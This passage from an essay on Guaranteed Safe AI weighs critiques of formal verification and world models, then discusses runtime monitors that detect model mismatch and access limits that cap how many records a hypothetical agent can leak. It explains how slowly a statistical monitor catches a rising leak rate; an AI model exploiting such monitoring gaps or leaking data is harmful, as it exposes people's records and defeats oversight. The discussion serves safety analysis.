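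But a model estimated from past behaviour has the same weakness. To avoid it, the proposal requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to overstate them where feasible. The statistical methods fall far short of this, since they bound only the probabilities of transitions that somebody has already listed. Overstating also has a drawback, because the maximum expected harm is often infinite if the modeller allows any probability from 0 to 1 wherever data are missing.

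Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees are out of reach for the physical world. No DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't be used to make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it can't crash. He reasons that these proofs would be extremely valuable, so several would already exist if they were remotely practical. This is a strong argument against broad guarantees. The drone study with PRISM doesn't refute it, because the study's results hold only for a model with estimated rates. The argument is weaker against narrow guarantees, such as those for network protocols, whose standards fix many of the probabilities.

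Dickson also holds that we have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. A commenter on the essay replied that the Standard Model and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Even if that is true, nobody can derive an agent's leak probability from particle physics. A usable world model has to leave out almost everything, and the dispute is about whether anyone can know that the omissions are harmless. In an open environment, proving this would require a reliable limit on what the modeller has failed to think of, and data about known transitions don't provide one.

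*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, lists Dickson's essay and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, as the most substantive critiques. A later paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe. It proves that a system that is both safe and trusted must fail on some problems that humans can easily and provably solve, though it notes that real deployments may use less strict definitions. The paper doesn't address whether a world model matches its environment, so it adds little to Dickson's case.

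A world model doesn't have to be perfect if a monitor can detect when it no longer fits and switch the system to a safe mode. How well this works depends on the harm. If the agent's leak probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a standard 5% test needs about 120 steps at work for a 90% chance of detecting the change, and the agent leaks about 24 times by then. That may be tolerable if the leaks are of addresses, but if a single leak exposes the whole database, the alarm comes after the damage is done.

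Restricting the environment is more reliable. If the agent can open the files of only 50 people during a job, it can't expose more than 50 people from those files, whatever its leak probability is. This cap doesn't require estimating p or q, but it depends on the access controls working.
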